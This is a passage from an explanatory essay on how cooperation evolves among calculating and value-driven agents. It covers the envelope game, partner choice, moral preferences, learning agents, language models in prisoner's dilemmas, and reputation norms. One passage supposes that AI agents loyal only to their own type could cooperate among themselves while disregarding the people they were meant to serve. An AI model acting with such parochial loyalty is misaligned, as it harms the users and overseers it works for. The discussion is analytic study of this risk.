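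An agent that cooperates only from calculation can also misjudge when it is safe to defect. *Predictable and predictive emotions* points out that people have always lived with some chance of meeting again, so natural selection may have favoured those who cooperated even when an encounter looked like a one-off. Suppose a calculating agent defects because it expects never to meet its partner again. If it is right, it gains 1 point over cooperating. If the partner would have stayed for four rounds on average, it earns 3 points instead of 8, a loss of 5. Defecting therefore gives a higher expected score only if the chance of error is below one in six.

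A well-calibrated calculator would allow for the chance of a mistake and cooperate in doubtful cases, so mistakes protect intrinsic cooperators mainly from overconfident calculators. But partners can deliberately raise the error rate, for example by making audited deals look unaudited. If a quarter of the deals that a calculator thinks are safe to defect on actually begin a four-round relationship, it loses an average of half a point per defection, and intrinsic cooperators score higher.

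### Cooperating without looking

In everyday life people care how others reach their decisions, unlike the partners considered so far. A colleague who agrees at once to read a draft makes a better impression than one who first asks how long it is, even if both end up reading it.

Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, built a model of this reaction called the envelope game. In each round, an agent receives a sealed envelope that contains its temptation to defect, which is usually low and occasionally high. The agent chooses whether to open the envelope, then cooperates or defects. Its partner sees both choices and decides whether to continue. If the partner stays, another round follows with probability *w*.

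Let *a* be the agent's payoff from cooperating in one round, and let the temptation be *c*<sub>low</sub> with probability *p* and *c*<sub>high</sub> otherwise. Suppose the partner leaves as soon as the agent opens an envelope. Cooperating without looking is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, if

*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *p* *c*<sub>low</sub> + (1 − *p*) *c*<sub>high</sub>.

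The left side is the value of the whole relationship, and the right side is the average temptation. If the partner tolerates looking and leaves only after a defection, the agent can wait for a high temptation and take it. Cooperation then needs the stricter condition *a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *c*<sub>high</sub>.

This example uses the four-round relationships from earlier. Cooperating earns each side 2 points per round. Defecting earns the agent 3 points nine times out of ten and 20 points one time in ten, and either way the partner loses 20. The table gives the agent's expected total.

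| Agent's strategy | Partner leaves if the agent looks | Partner leaves only after a defection |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate without looking | 8 | 8 |
| Look, and always cooperate | 2 | 8 |
| Look, and defect when the temptation is high | 3.8 | 11.7 |
| Always defect | 4.7 | 4.7 |

A calculator does very well with a tolerant partner, but the partner loses 0.6 points on average by dealing with it. A partner that leaves when it sees the calculator open the envelope loses only 0.2. With such partners, a calculator earns at most 4.7 points, while an agent that never looks earns 8. An agent that looks but would cooperate anyway also loses its partner, although it would have been just as reliable as one that never looks.

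With these numbers, not looking is an equilibrium as long as the high temptation is no more than 53 points, while cooperation with looking survives only up to 8. Not looking is therefore valuable between 8 and 53 points, where large temptations are rare but big enough to tempt a calculator. Below 8, calculation does no harm. Hoffman and colleagues give the example of a business partner who could cut you out of a deal but would lose a far more valuable partnership by doing so. You don't need to worry about whether such a partner is calculating. You also have little reason to mind calculation if defections would hurt you only slightly.

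Hoffman and colleagues then let both sides evolve under the replicator dynamics from thousands of random starting mixtures. Some populations ended in universal defection. In others, agents stopped looking, while their partners settled into a mixture of those that left when an agent looked and those that left only after a defection. Not looking was stable only if enough partners left when an agent looked, at least about 47% of them in the example above.

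This requirement makes the arrangement vulnerable to the kind of drift that weakens tit-for-tat. When no agent ever looks, partners that would tolerate looking earn the same as partners that would not, so their share can grow by chance. Hoffman and colleagues answer that even a small chance of looking makes it worthwhile for the partner to check whether the agent looks, so occasional calculators keep partners suspicious.

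*Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) extends the idea to a game that isn't repeated. Someone who doesn't look at the payoffs signals that a high temptation will not sway them, which makes them a more attractive partner.

Careful thought makes an agent look untrustworthy only when the agent is weighing whether keeping its word still benefits it. Hoffman and colleagues observe that voters want a politician to think hard about casualties before a war, but not about re-election. Similarly, a purchasing agent can spend hours working out what would help its supplier, and check the supplier's record too, without losing anyone's trust.

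The model depends on the strong assumption that an agent cannot look secretly. Hoffman and colleagues defend it for people, whose questions and response times reveal that they are looking. An AI agent that has to ask someone else for a price or a deadline also reveals this. But an agent that already has the information can run the calculation in private, and if it gives every answer after the same delay, its response time reveals nothing either.

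### Whether people reward it

In *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (2016), Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues tested the idea on people in two experiments. Participants could pay to help someone and then played a trust game with an observer. In the first experiment they chose whether to find out exactly what helping would cost, and in the second the researchers measured how long they spent considering the cost. In both, participants were more likely to help without calculating when the observer could see how they decided. Observers trusted the uncalculating helpers more, and those helpers were in fact more trustworthy.

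Later attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. FORRT, which keeps an atlas of replications, records one attempt and marks it as failed. That attempt was part of *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024), which reran 26 online experiments and replicated the results of 54% of them. It tested only one result from each paper, so the failure may not extend to Jordan and colleagues' other findings.

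Engeler and Raihani (2024) ran a larger version with 1,306 pairs of people in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*. One person in each pair could pay to help the victim of a cheat, and could check the price before deciding. The second person then chose how much of 10 pence to send to the first. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the first person chose how much to return.

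78% of the potential helpers looked up the price when nobody could see them check, compared with 69% when the other player could see. Helpers who had not looked gave back 48.7% of what they received, while those who had looked gave back 43.5%. Not looking was therefore a real but modest sign of trustworthiness.

The observers sent 63.4% of their money to helpers who hadn't checked the price of helping and 60.6% to those who had, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among observers who understood the instructions best, the gap was wider (68.3% against 62.7%) and just significant. Engeler and Raihani also found no clear advantage for people who punished the cheat without checking the price, which counts against Hoffman and colleagues' suggestion that anger works as a way of punishing without looking.

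Even small reactions could matter, because the calculator's advantage is also small. The calculator earns 2.02 per encounter and the intrinsic cooperator earns 2, so the calculator falls behind if its reputation for calculating loses it just over 1% of its deals. Partners would have good reason to prefer the intrinsic cooperator. A cooperator earns the full 2 with an intrinsic cooperator but averages 1.94 with a calculator, because it loses 1 point in 2% of those encounters.

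Trust doesn't always require good intentions, however. In the model from *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, people contribute to a joint effort because it wins them trust later, and contributors tend to be patient. Observers who trust them are relying on that patience, so a patient agent that cooperates from calculation also makes a satisfactory partner for most purposes.

### Goals that pay because they are not about payoff

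Visible goals other than a conscience can also raise an agent's payoff. Suppose two agents can divide 4 points if they agree, and one of them makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the responder cares only about its payoff, it will accept anything above 0, so it gets an offer barely above 0. If it hates unfair divisions and refuses anything less than half, and the proposer knows this, it gets 2 points and never has to carry out the refusal.

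The economists Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel showed in 2007 that this effect is very general. In almost every game they considered, an agent can get a higher payoff by having goals that differ in some way from maximising that payoff, because other players respond to those goals. So where agents can observe each other's goals, selection should not produce a population of pure payoff maximisers. Wang and Wu place later work by Akdeniz and van Veelen in the same tradition, which goes back to Frank. This work shows how evolution can favour commitment to behaviour that would otherwise be irrational.

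Given these results, we can't assume that a calculating agent must win because it aims directly at what selection rewards. The results give less support to cooperation in particular, because the agent that refuses unfair offers gains from being stubborn, and a vengeful agent or one that drives very hard bargains might gain in the same way. Valuing cooperation helps an agent when it opens up deals that partners would otherwise refuse, but in other games a different distortion of the agent's preferences may help more.

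### Would enough computing power make values unnecessary?

Some people who think about competition among many AI agents go further than the argument for the calculator. They think values are compressed game theory. Rules such as "do not steal" summarise what generations of people learned about living among others who remember, retaliate and form coalitions. People need these rules because they cannot work out the consequences of every possible theft. An agent with enough computing power could do the full calculation each time and would not need the rules. It might still cooperate, perhaps always, if it never found a good moment to defect. But it would keep calculating when best to defect, and would have no values in the moral philosopher's sense.

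This is a plausible account of one function of values. A rule of thumb saves effort, but it saves less as computation becomes more efficient. The threshold of 0.02 points per encounter illustrates this numerically. If the only advantage of conviction were that it is quicker than thinking, better hardware would eventually remove that advantage.

The envelope game shows another use for conviction. Suppose an agent that cooperates from calculation has unlimited computing power, so it can easily open the envelope and analyse the contents. It correctly concludes that 20 points now are worth more than 8 over the whole relationship. It still ends up with 4.7 at most, because its partner can foresee the decision and leaves. The agent's own computing power doesn't change how accurately others predict it. If its partners get better computers too, they will foresee more of its defections, and being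 unable to commit will hurt it more.

A very capable calculator would presumably notice this and look for a way to bind itself. It could adopt a goal that rules out defection, which would make it an intrinsic cooperator, whatever its reasons. It could also keep its selfish goals and sign an enforceable contract or act through a program that its partner can read. Commitment is therefore useful at any level of computing power, but valuing cooperation is only one way to commit. Conviction helps most clearly where the other methods fail, such as when nobody can list all the situations a contract should cover, or when a court could not tell careful work from careless work.

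None of this helps the intrinsic cooperator if calculators can imitate its conviction perfectly, because the calculator then gets its 0.02 back.

### Language models that reason

Some language models reason through a problem in text before they answer, so researchers can test whether deliberation changes how they treat others. Two studies from 2025, by Li and Shirado and by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, suggested that reasoning models cooperated less and free-rode more on others' contributions. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that the difference has largely disappeared, because models that don't reason now defect as well.

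Tewolde and colleagues tested six models in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player game in which each player could contribute to a common fund. The recent models nearly always defected when they played once with no way to make agreements. Average payoffs came to 7%, on a scale where 0% is the payoff from universal defection and 100% is the payoff from full cooperation. The researchers ran one model, Gemini 3 Flash, both with and without reasoning, and it still defected when it had to give its decision with no explanation.

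The exception was GPT-4o, an older model that cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Its explanations do not suggest much conviction. In some cases it identified defection as the better move but still chose at random, in order to stay unpredictable.

Tewolde and colleagues suspect that developers now train all their models, including those that answer directly, on text that earlier reasoning models produced. If so, a model can learn the results of calculation as a habit, which in Bear and Rand's terms means that deliberation has changed its intuition. This weakens the argument that calculation takes a lot of computation, since the earlier models do the reasoning once and the new model then defects without repeating it.

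These results are weaker evidence of what the models value than they may appear, because Tewolde and colleagues instructed every model to maximise its own points. That instruction made each model a strategic agent, and a strategic agent should defect in a one-shot dilemma. The same model might behave differently if its user asked it to treat the other side fairly. The experiment does show that these models' training did not override a plain instruction to be selfish. Hardly any of the models' explanations mentioned trust or the common good.

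The same models cooperated far more once cooperation could serve their own interests. Average payoffs rose to 59% of the full-cooperation level when the models played the same partner repeatedly, and to 70% when they could hand their decision to a mediator whose rules everyone knew in advance. Payoffs reached 80% with contracts that moved points between players according to what each did. The models proposed these contracts themselves and voted on which one to use. They most often gave their own payoff as the reason for cooperating.

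## Choosing partners

A cooperator that recognises an exploiter can refuse to help it, but still gains nothing from the meeting. If agents can choose whom they deal with, cooperators can choose each other, leaving exploiters to deal only with other exploiters. In the donation game, each cooperator then earns 2 points per meeting and each exploiter earns 0.

Letting agents choose their partners can greatly increase cooperation. In the simulations in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, where agents knew something about each other's records, cooperation rose from 52% when partners were assigned to 96% when agents chose their own.

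### Competing to be chosen

In a biological market, organisms exchange goods or services and can choose their trading partners. Hammerstein and Noë (2016), in *Biological trade and markets*, argue that being able to choose partners can be enough to keep these exchanges honest without contracts or courts. For example, the Hawaiian bobtail squid feeds luminous bacteria in an organ, and their light hides the squid's outline from below. The squid eliminates bacteria that stay dark, so bacteria have to produce light to stay in the organ.

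Partner choice also makes individuals compete to be chosen. In *The coevolution of choosiness and cooperation*, McNamara, Barta and colleagues (2008) simulated individuals who inherited both a level of cooperativeness and a minimum level they would accept in a partner. An individual whose partner fell below that minimum could look for another, though searching reduced its payoff. Choosy partners made it worthwhile to be generous, because stingy individuals kept losing their partners. As generous individuals became easier to find, being choosy also became more worthwhile. McNamara and colleagues call the resulting competition competitive altruism.

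In *Choosiness for Cooperation*, Yam reports that choosiness and cooperation rise together when individuals play many rounds, which corresponds to a long life. The donation game shows why. A partner that gives half the usual help provides 1.5 points per round instead of 3. An agent with four rounds left loses 6 points by staying, so it should leave only if it would lose fewer than 6 points finding a normal partner. With 40 rounds left, it would lose 60 points by staying, and even a slightly stingy partner might be worth replacing.

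Choosiness can fade, just as vigilance can among tit-for-tat players. If everyone were equally generous, standards for partners would fall, and stingier agents could return.

### Assortment and the moral agent

Partner choice works by changing who meets whom. Assortment measures this as the chance that a cooperator's partner is a cooperator, minus the chance that an exploiter's partner is a cooperator. If these chances are 70% and 30%, assortment is 0.4. It is 0 when agents meet at random and 1 when each type meets only its own type.

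Let *r* be the degree of assortment. The chance of receiving help in a meeting is higher by *r* for unconditional cooperators than for exploiters. This is worth 3*r* points to the cooperators, and they lose 1 point by helping, so they earn more than exploiters when 3*r* > 1, or *r* > 1/3. More generally, if the helper loses *c* points and the recipient gains *b*, the condition is *r* > *c*/*b*. At an assortment of 0.4, cooperators earn 0.2 points more per meeting than exploiters, even though they help everyone they meet.

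Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, asked which preferences assortment would favour if nobody could see what anyone else valued. Their answer is an agent torn between its own payoff and a moral question: what would happen if everybody acted as I do? When it plays *x* and its partner plays *y*, its utility is

*U*(*x*, *y*) = (1 − κ) π(*x*, *y*) + κ π(*x*, *x*).

Here π is the material payoff, and κ is the weight on morality, between 0 and 1. The first term is what the agent actually earns. The other is what it would earn if its partner copied its choice. At κ = 0 the agent is purely selfish, and at κ = 1 it always does what would be best if everyone did it, in the spirit of the philosopher Immanuel Kant. In the donation game, its utilities are:

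| The agent's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 3κ − 1 |
| Defect | 3 − 3κ | 0 |

Cooperating is better than defecting by 3κ − 1 in both columns. If κ is above one third, the agent therefore cooperates whatever its partner does, which makes it an intrinsic, unconditional cooperator. If κ is below one third, it always defects.

Alger and Weibull prove that the evolutionarily stable weight on morality, κ, equals the degree of assortment, *r*. A rare newcomer that plays *x* in a population that plays *y* meets another newcomer with probability *r* and earns π(*x*, *x*). Otherwise it meets a resident and earns π(*x*, *y*). Its average payoff therefore equals the moral agent's utility with κ = *r*. Residents with κ = *r* already choose a strategy that maximises this payoff, so a newcomer that behaves differently cannot do better.

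A population with too much or too little morality can be invaded by another type. Suppose assortment is 0.2 and the residents, with κ = 0.5, all cooperate. They earn 2 each, but a rare exploiter meets them 80% of the time and earns 2.4 on average. If assortment is 0.5 and the residents are selfish, they earn 0, while rare cooperators meet each other half the time and earn 0.5 on average.

This result qualifies the earlier finding that hidden values favour selfishness, because that finding assumes agents meet at random. If agents meet others like themselves often enough, those with a conscience can prosper even though nobody can see their values. But Alger and Weibull take the degree of this assortment as given. They attribute it to family ties, neighbourhoods, schools and shared culture, and don't explain how agents might create it by choosing partners.

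### Leaving a bad partner

Agents can create assortment just by leaving their partners. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) simulated repeated donation games in which either player could end the relationship after any round. Both then drew new partners at random from the unpaired players. Nobody knew how a new partner had behaved before.

The option to leave lets a cheat escape retaliation. If everyone else cooperates from the first round, an agent that defects once, leaves and does the same to each new partner earns 3 points every round, while honest agents earn at most 2. A population that cooperates fully from the start of every relationship therefore can't be in equilibrium.

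One remedy is to begin each relationship by defecting, and to cooperate only with a partner that stays. Graser and colleagues, following earlier work, call this opening a trust-building phase. Suppose that pairs that stay together play four rounds on average. With one opening round of mutual defection, honest agents average 1.5 points per round. A cheat that stays through the opening, then defects once against a cooperating partner and leaves, does worse, averaging about 1.3. One opening round is enough when the chance of meeting again is at least one half, but agents need two if the chance is only 40%.

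The opening wastes half a point per round in this example. If agents could recognise each other as committed cooperators, they could skip the opening and earn the full 2 points. Visible values are therefore useful even in long relationships, where strategic agents can also cooperate.

The option to leave raised cooperation by an average of 42% across the benefits and relationship lengths that Graser and colleagues tested, despite the wasted rounds. That figure depends on the range they tested, but in every setting cooperation was at least as high with the option as without it.

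Leaving helps because it sorts the population. Reciprocators that find each other stay together, while exploiters keep returning to the pool of free agents and increasingly meet each other. Graser and colleagues compared agents that leave after a partner defects with agents that stay and defect forever in response. Leaving is the weaker punishment when exploiters are rare, because it frees them to find new victims, but as they become more common, they fill the pool and leaving punishes them more. With a benefit of 3, a cost of 1 and an 80% chance of another round, agents that left earned more than agents that stayed and retaliated in every mixture from which cooperation could recover.

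The sorting also removes more of the overly trusting cooperators, which stay with partners that exploit them. Normally, these cooperators spread by drift and let exploiters back in. The sorting protects against this only partially, and cooperation still breaks down eventually.

Being able to leave a partner also makes it easier for a population of exploiters to become cooperative. Where everyone defects, an agent that leaves after every round earns 0 like the rest, so its type can become common by chance. Once leavers are common, a newcomer that defects once, stays, and then cooperates with any partner that also stayed will cooperate only with its own type, because leavers don't stay. This works however short relationships are, whereas the route through suspicious tit-for-tat requires them to last long enough.

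### Goodwill and the division of gains

Agents that choose each other as partners must also be able to trust each other afterwards. Two selfish agents that pick each other for a single donation game will still both defect. An agent's values therefore matter both when it looks for a partner and when it has to keep its side of the bargain.

Wang and Wu built a model that covers both. Each agent pairs with one other and plays a game once. The pair can agree on any plan that is self-enforcing, meaning that each agent, given its own preferences, wants to carry out its part if the other does. The plan can include tossing a coin to decide who does what. The matching is stable when no two agents would both strictly prefer to leave their partners and carry out some other self-enforcing plan together. Selection then acts on the material payoffs.

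Wang and Wu say that a type prevails if it earns at least as much as any rival in every stable matching, whatever each type's share of the population. This test covers both small and large invasions, but it allows ties, so a type that passes might not drive out its rivals.

Suppose at first that agents can see what others value. Purely selfish agents fail the test in the donation game, because mutual defection is the only plan they can trust each other to follow. They pass only in games where self-interest alone can sustain the best joint outcome.

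Agents that care equally about both parties' payoffs do well in the donation game. Such an agent prefers to deal with another cooperator, because mutual cooperation earns the pair 4 points, split equally, while being exploited earns the pair only 2. This preference leads it to leave exploiters without holding a grudge against them, so general goodwill can survive in this game.

It runs into trouble when the gains are unequal. In one of Wang and Wu's examples, recast here as a joint job, an agent that accepts the tedious part earns 2 points and its partner earns 8. If both insist on the better part, they earn 3 each. If they take turns or toss a coin for the better part, each earns 5 on average.

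An agent that cares only about the total is as happy with a split of 2 and 8 as with 5 and 5, because both add up to 10. A rival might also insist on the full 10 but want as much of it as possible for itself. Suppose each type makes up half the population, and a fifth of each type is in mixed pairs, where the generous agent always does the tedious part and gets 2 points while the rival gets 8. The rest take turns with their own type and average 5 points each. Overall, the rivals average 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 8 = 5.6 points, while the generous agents average 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4.

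The generous agents could escape by pairing with each other, but they don't want to because they already have the highest total they can get. Partner choice protects only agents that object to how their partners treat them. In some stable matchings both types earn 5, so the generous type doesn't always fall behind, but it can never get ahead.

Wang and Wu identify two types that pass their test in every game of this kind. One is the rival just described, the "morally constrained selfish" type, which puts efficiency first and its own payoff second. If two such agents were each getting less than half of the largest total a pair can produce, they could leave their partners and take turns with each other. So in a stable matching, practically all of them get at least half. Because no pair can exceed that total, no other type can average more than half.

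The other type, which Wang and Wu call parochial efficient, also wants the largest total, but only when its partner is of its own type. It places no value on dealing with anyone else. Its members pair only with each other, so an agent that takes the worse role gives up points to another member. The type's average is still half the largest total, even if some members do badly.

Caring less about the other party than about oneself doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an agent values a point for its partner at half a point for itself. It will give up 1 point to give its partner 3, because it values those 3 points at 1.5. It won't give up 1 point to give its partner 1.5, which it values at only 0.75, even though two agents that helped each other this way would both gain. Wang and Wu show that for every fixed weight between 0 and 1, there is some game in which agents with that weight lose.

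### Loyalty when values are hidden

The selfish but efficient type depends on finding others like itself. In Wang and Wu's model of hidden values, agents see only public labels and know the mix of types that carries each label. Any agent with the right label can answer an invitation to form a new pair, including agents that will not follow the plan.

In another example, the best total is 6, divided into 4 for one role and 2 for the other, so agents that take turns average 3 each. Suppose a fifth of the population is selfish but efficient, and all of these agents are stuck in the worse role. They share a label with a group of rivals, and only 40% of the agents with that label are of their own type. If an agent leaves to find a partner with the same label to take turns with, it may get a rival that insists on the better role every time. The expected value of leaving is only 1.8, less than the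 2 the agent already gets. It therefore stays, and its type averages 2 while the rivals average 3.25.

A parochial agent in the same position would leave, because its partner is of another type. It values the current deal at 0, so any chance of finding a partner of its own type is an improvement. Wang and Wu prove that the parochial type therefore keeps its advantage even when values are hidden. The selfish but efficient type can lose its advantage whenever the best joint outcome requires unequal roles, as in this example.

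Partner choice thus favours cooperators that protect their own share of the gains. When agents' values are hard to observe, it may also favour loyalty to one's own group over goodwill towards everyone. Agents loyal only to their own group would cooperate fully within it but care nothing for outsiders, who might include the people the agents were meant to serve.

In a single donation game, the hidden-values result still requires labels that distinguish parochial agents from selfish ones. In a stable matching, all agents that share a label with parochial agents must cooperate efficiently, which selfish agents would never do in this game. Wang and Wu suggest informally that labels could become more precise as agents watch what happens when others form new pairs. The advantage of loyalty therefore depends on conduct becoming known, and a good enough mimic could still undermine it.

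The model also leaves out the main reason to deal with outsiders, because every pair plays the same game. Hammerstein and Noë expect trade to be strongest between different species, since each can supply what the other lacks. Suppose a coding agent and a data-gathering agent can do work for each other that gives the recipient 10 points and takes 1 from the agent doing it. Each earns 9 by cooperating, while loyal agents that deal only with their own type earn 2.

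Loyalty can also take other forms. In one of Wang and Wu's examples, there are two types of agent, and each cares only about partners of the opposite type. An evenly balanced population of these agents resists every small invasion. Wang and Wu also cite a 2026 work by Avataneo, which found that selection favours equal treatment of everyone when agents are unlikely to meet the same partner again, and favouritism when they are likely to. That work assumed random matching, but it suggests that narrow loyalty needn't win everywhere.

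### Learning agents that pick their partners

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, tested moral agents in a small simulated market by training populations of 16 simple programs that learned from rewards by trial and error. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent saw the others' last moves, picked a partner and played a prisoner's dilemma with it. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 4 and the cooperator got 0.

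Some agents learned to maximise their own points, while others had a moral reward built in. One moral type valued the pair's total payoff, another valued equal payoffs, a third valued being kind, and a fourth lost reward for defecting against a partner that had cooperated on its previous move. Four antisocial types had the opposite aims. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each of the others.

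Cooperation peaked at about 70%, in the populations where most agents valued the total payoff or kindness. In those populations, 11 of the 16 agents (69%) had a pro-social reward, so partner choice seems to have led few of the others to cooperate. Selfish agents mostly defected. The pro-social agents generally earned fewer points than the selfish and antisocial ones, which exploited them.

The agents with a rule against betraying cooperators did worst. They learned to pick partners that had just defected, because with such a partner they could not break their rule. They then cooperated anyway, and the defectors exploited them. Their rule concerned only their own conduct, not whether cooperation succeeded. Such a rule can leave an agent indifferent to cooperative partners or even attracted to defectors, whereas an agent that values the joint outcome has a reason to look for cooperative partners.

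Tennant and colleagues kept each agent's reward fixed, and no type multiplied or died out. Their results show which types would have been at a disadvantage if agents with more points had been copied more, but not which types would have survived. The agents also could not refuse a partner that picked them, so exploiters could keep picking the same partners.

Populations of purely selfish learners can do better than these mixed ones. Tennant and colleagues explain that selfish agents want cooperative partners and reward cooperation by choosing them. Antisocial agents and the rule-followers weaken the demand for cooperative partners.

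A later study, *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (Leung, Turrini and colleagues, 2026), examined how much selfish learners need to know about each other to cooperate. Agents that remembered only their own dealings did not sustain cooperation. When one randomly chosen bystander also watched each game, more than 90% of games in a population of 30 ended in mutual cooperation. With 50 agents the figure fell to about 85%, and adding a second bystander raised it above 90% again. Most agents ended up playing tit-for-tat, copying the last move they had recorded for their partner, and many of the rest always cooperated.

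None of these learners valued cooperation for its own sake. So partner choice can lead strategic agents to cooperate too, where agents interact often and can learn how others behaved.

Language models don't always cooperate more when they keep the same partner. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared people with several models, pairing them either with one fixed partner or with shuffled ones. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with shuffled ones. Gemma's rate fell only from 93% with a fixed partner to 88% with shuffled ones, Qwen cooperated in every round of both versions, and Phi cooperated more with shuffled partners (50%) than with a fixed one (28%).

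An agent that treats strangers as well as lasting partners gives nobody a reason to stay with it. The study assigned the partners, so it doesn't show whom the models would have chosen. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) let language-model players end a match and switch to a new opponent, but it did not examine more complex ways of selecting partners.

### When agents cannot walk away

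Partner choice gives an agent a reason to cooperate only if its partners can switch to someone else. Hammerstein and Noë describe cleaner fish, which eat parasites and dead skin off other fish but sometimes take a bite of healthy tissue. The same cleaners give better service to fish that can swim to another cleaner than to fish that can't.

An experiment with wild vervet monkeys produced a similar effect. Researchers made a low-ranking female the only one who could provide food to her group, and the others groomed her more in return. When the researchers gave a second female the same ability, the extra grooming the first received shrank significantly.

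An agent that would lose a lot by leaving its partner is in much the same position as one with no alternatives. Suppose that an agent could earn 8 points over four rounds with a new cooperative partner, but would lose 6 by moving. It will stay with its present partner for anything above 2 points in total, or half a point per round. An AI agent could be in this position if its records and tools worked only on one company's platform. The partner can keep most of the gains without ever defecting outright, and an agent that guards its share carefully is no better off, because its threat to leave is not credible.

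Some parties are also too strong to refuse. Hammerstein and Noë describe an aquatic parasite that enters a fish, destroys its tongue and attaches itself to the stub as a replacement. Once its tongue is gone, the fish is better off with the parasite than without it. A company that controlled the only route to an agent's customers could similarly cut off access and then sell it back. The agent would be worse off than if the company had never come along, even though every later payment would look like a mutually beneficial trade.

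## Reputation and punishment

An exploiter that loses one partner can look for another that has never heard of it. Records of past behaviour make this harder, because an agent can check how a stranger has treated others before deciding whether to help. Biologists call the resulting cooperation indirect reciprocity, in which third parties that know an agent has helped somebody later help that agent. Records are less useful in a shared project that nobody can be excluded from, but agents can still deter exploiters there by fining them.

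### How much agents need to know

Suppose cooperators help every partner except those they know to be exploiters, and a cooperator knows its partner's record with probability *k*. In a population of such cooperators, everyone gives and receives help in every meeting and earns *b* − *c*. A lone exploiter gets help only from partners that don't know its record, so it averages (1 − *k*)*b*. Cooperators earn more than the exploiter if

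*b* − *c* > (1 − *k*)*b*, which simplifies to *k* > *c*/*b*.

If helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the partner 3, cooperators need to know the records of more than a third of their partners to outscore a lone exploiter. If they know half of them, the exploiter averages 1.5 points per meeting, while cooperators earn 2.

Nowak and Sigmund (1998) derived this condition in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* and compared it to Hamilton's rule, under which animals evolve to help relatives whose relatedness to them exceeds *c*/*b*. The same ratio is the minimum chance of meeting again that tit-for-tat needs, and the minimum assortment that unconditional cooperators need.

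Meeting this condition protects cooperators that are already common. To spread from a smaller share, they must reach the threshold for imperfect recognition, because an agent without its partner's record treats an exploiter as a cooperator. In this case the threshold is (1 − *k*)/(2*k*), where *k* is the share of records that cooperators know. Cooperators that know 90% of records can spread once they make up 5.6% of the population, but they need to make up half the population if they know 50% of records, and three quarters if they know 40%.

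Agents also have to last long enough for their records to matter. In Nowak and Sigmund's model, an agent either gives or receives in each round. With the payoffs used here, cooperation is stable only if agents last, on average, more than two rounds when they know every record, more than five when they know half, and more than eleven when they know 40%.

Agents in a large population are less likely to know each other's records. Nowak and Sigmund ran simulations in which about ten bystanders saw each act, whatever the size of the population. Cooperative strategies averaged 90% of a population of 20, 47% of a population of 50 and 18% of a population of 100. AI agents could avoid this problem with a registry they can all read. The threshold may also depend on how agents use what they know. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* replaces good and bad reputations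 with a continuous scale. In its model, missing information mainly affects how the population settles down, not whether cooperation is stable.

### Why refusing an exploiter can look bad

Nowak and Sigmund's agents used a rule called image scoring. An agent's score rises by one when it helps and falls by one when it refuses, whoever the other party is. An agent that refuses to help an exploiter therefore lowers its own score.

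This gives a strategic agent a reason to help exploiters. Refusing saves it 1 point now, but it loses 3 points if its next partner holds the refusal against it. If more than a third of partners would do so, the agent does better by helping the exploiter.

Bad records can also spread among agents that follow the rule faithfully. Suppose that 10% of the population are exploiters, the rest help only agents that helped last time, and everyone knows what everyone else did last. After one round, 10% of the rule-followers have met an exploiter, refused to help it and acquired a bad record. In the next round, 19% of them meet an agent with a bad record and refuse to help. After seven rounds more than half of them have bad records, and eventually nobody helps anybody, even though no rule-follower has ever refused an agent with a good record.

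Nowak and Sigmund (2005) point out in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity* that agents can interrupt this chain if they don't know their partner's record or if they help everybody. If agents in the example know only 90% of records, about 53% of the rule-followers have good records in the long run. Some ignorance therefore helps when the rule for judging is this crude.

### Norms that excuse justified refusals

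A better rule takes into account whom the agent refused. Under all four norms below, helping an agent with a good record counts as good, and refusing to help one counts as bad. The norms differ in how they judge actions toward agents with bad records.

| Norm | Helping an agent with a bad record | Refusing an agent with a bad record |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | good |
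| Stern judging | bad | good |
| Shunning | bad | bad |

In *How should we define goodness?* (2004), Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for norms that could sustain cooperation. They allowed a judgement to depend on what the agent did, its own record and the other party's record. With only good and bad records, this gives 256 ways to judge an act and 16 ways to decide whom to help, or 4,096 combinations. Eight of them, now known as the leading eight, keep cooperation stable. All eight distinguish a justified refusal to help from an unjustified one. They include simple standing and stern judging, but not image scoring or shunning.

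The distinction requires more information. To judge a refusal, an observer must know the record of the agent who was refused, and that record depends on whom that agent had refused before. People seem to use such information when they have it. Nowak and Sigmund's 2005 review describes an experiment in which participants gave more when they knew their partner's last action, and still more when they also knew the record of the person it affected.

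The choice of norm also matters for learning agents. *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026) trained 500 simple programs to play single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with random partners. A central system gave each program a good or bad record. The population learned to cooperate under stern judging and simple standing, but to defect under image scoring and shunning. Under the two successful norms, cooperation rose sharply once enough programs helped selectively, and stern judging needed fewer of them. The programs learned only from their own payoffs, so a good norm can produce cooperation even when no agent values it for its own sake.

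Chiva Gil also found that success depended on the learning algorithm. This may help explain why Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025), in *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, got universal defection from a similar kind of learner when it could use only records and past moves. Their scoring may also have contributed, since it deducted a point for every refusal, justified or not.

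### When agents disagree about a record

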